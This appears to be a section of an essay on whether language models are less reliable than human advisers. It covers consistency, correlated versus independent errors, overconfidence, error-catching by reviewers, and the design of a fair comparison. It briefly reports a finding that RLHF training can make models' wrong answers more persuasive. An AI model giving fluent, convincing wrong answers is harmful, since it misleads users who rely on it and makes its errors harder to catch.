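Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled a broken tool well but did worse when someone rephrased the request. Calibration had improved noticeably, but on GAIA models had not become better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it. Users therefore had little help in deciding which results to check.

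The researchers contrast these results with engineering standards such as American aviation rules, which aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No individual person meets that standard either. Airlines approach it with checklists, instruments and a second pilot, so it is a standard for systems that include people. The study can't show whether a human assistant would have been more consistent, because no people did the GAIA or τ-bench tasks in it.

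### How human and model errors differ

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that human error does not excuse the limitations of language models, because the two err for different reasons. People lie, misremember and fail to think things through, while a model produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting likely words. This is a reasonable argument about how to build better AI, but someone choosing between two sources of advice needs to know how often each is wrong, whatever the cause. Marcus also claims that models never check their facts, which is no longer true of products that search for evidence and revise a draft.

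The cause still matters when it affects who gets the wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same question, and each adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 people will get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that is wrong on 5% of questions and always repeats its answers, the average error rate is the same, but all 1,000 people get a wrong answer on one question in 20 and nobody does on the rest.

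Second opinions lose much of their value when they share the same mistakes. If three specialists each err independently 10% of the time, at least two of them are wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If a model is also wrong 10% of the time but repeats the same mistakes, asking it three times leaves the error rate at 10%.

Real models repeat some of their errors, but not all. When Kalai and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question twice, GPT-5 repeated about a third of its wrong answers and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated about two-thirds. Asking a different company's model may reveal more errors than asking the same model again. For example, three chatbots gave three different meanings for "PGGB". Human errors are not fully independent either, since people share misconceptions and copy from one another.

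People probably admit complete ignorance more readily than models do. Few would invent a meaning for an abbreviation they had never seen. But people are poor judges of what they think they know. In experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1977, people were consistently overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions, and many were willing to bet money on them. Models vary widely. On the AA-Omniscience test of specialist facts, Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses, while some other models guess most of the time, so neither people nor models have a general advantage here.

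Readers often miss errors by both language models and human writers. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more persuasive. Fluent answers also lack the hesitation that might prompt someone to check. Errors in print tend to go uncorrected too. In a 2007 study, Maier found that newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the stories in which sources had identified factual errors.

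The standard set by a specialist whose work is reviewed therefore depends on how easy the errors are to spot. If a share e of the work is wrong and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, e(1 − c) remains. A specialist and a model with the same error rate before review can thus have different rates after it. Suppose both are wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewer catches 60% of the specialist's errors but only 30% of the model's, because they are harder to spot. The final error rates are 2% for the specialist and 3.5% for the model.

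Review can also make an unreliable assistant useful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may work well for a programmer who checks its code but be unacceptable for a company that lets it issue refunds unsupervised.

### The missing baseline for rare facts

The ceiling claim is partly about rare facts, where the evidence on people is weakest. Artificial Analysis lists no human score for AA-Omniscience, on which Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right without looking anything up. An average person answering these specialist questions from memory would almost certainly do far worse, while a specialist with the right reference book might well do better. Neither comparison would be fair, since a model can also use a reference book.

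A fair test would give people and models the same questions, sources and time, and let both abstain. It would also have to be large. If people were wrong on 2% of the questions and a model on 4%, a study would need about 1,100 questions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per question, the human answers alone would take 550 hours. Comparing models with specialists whose answers are reviewed would take longer, because a second person would have to check every answer.
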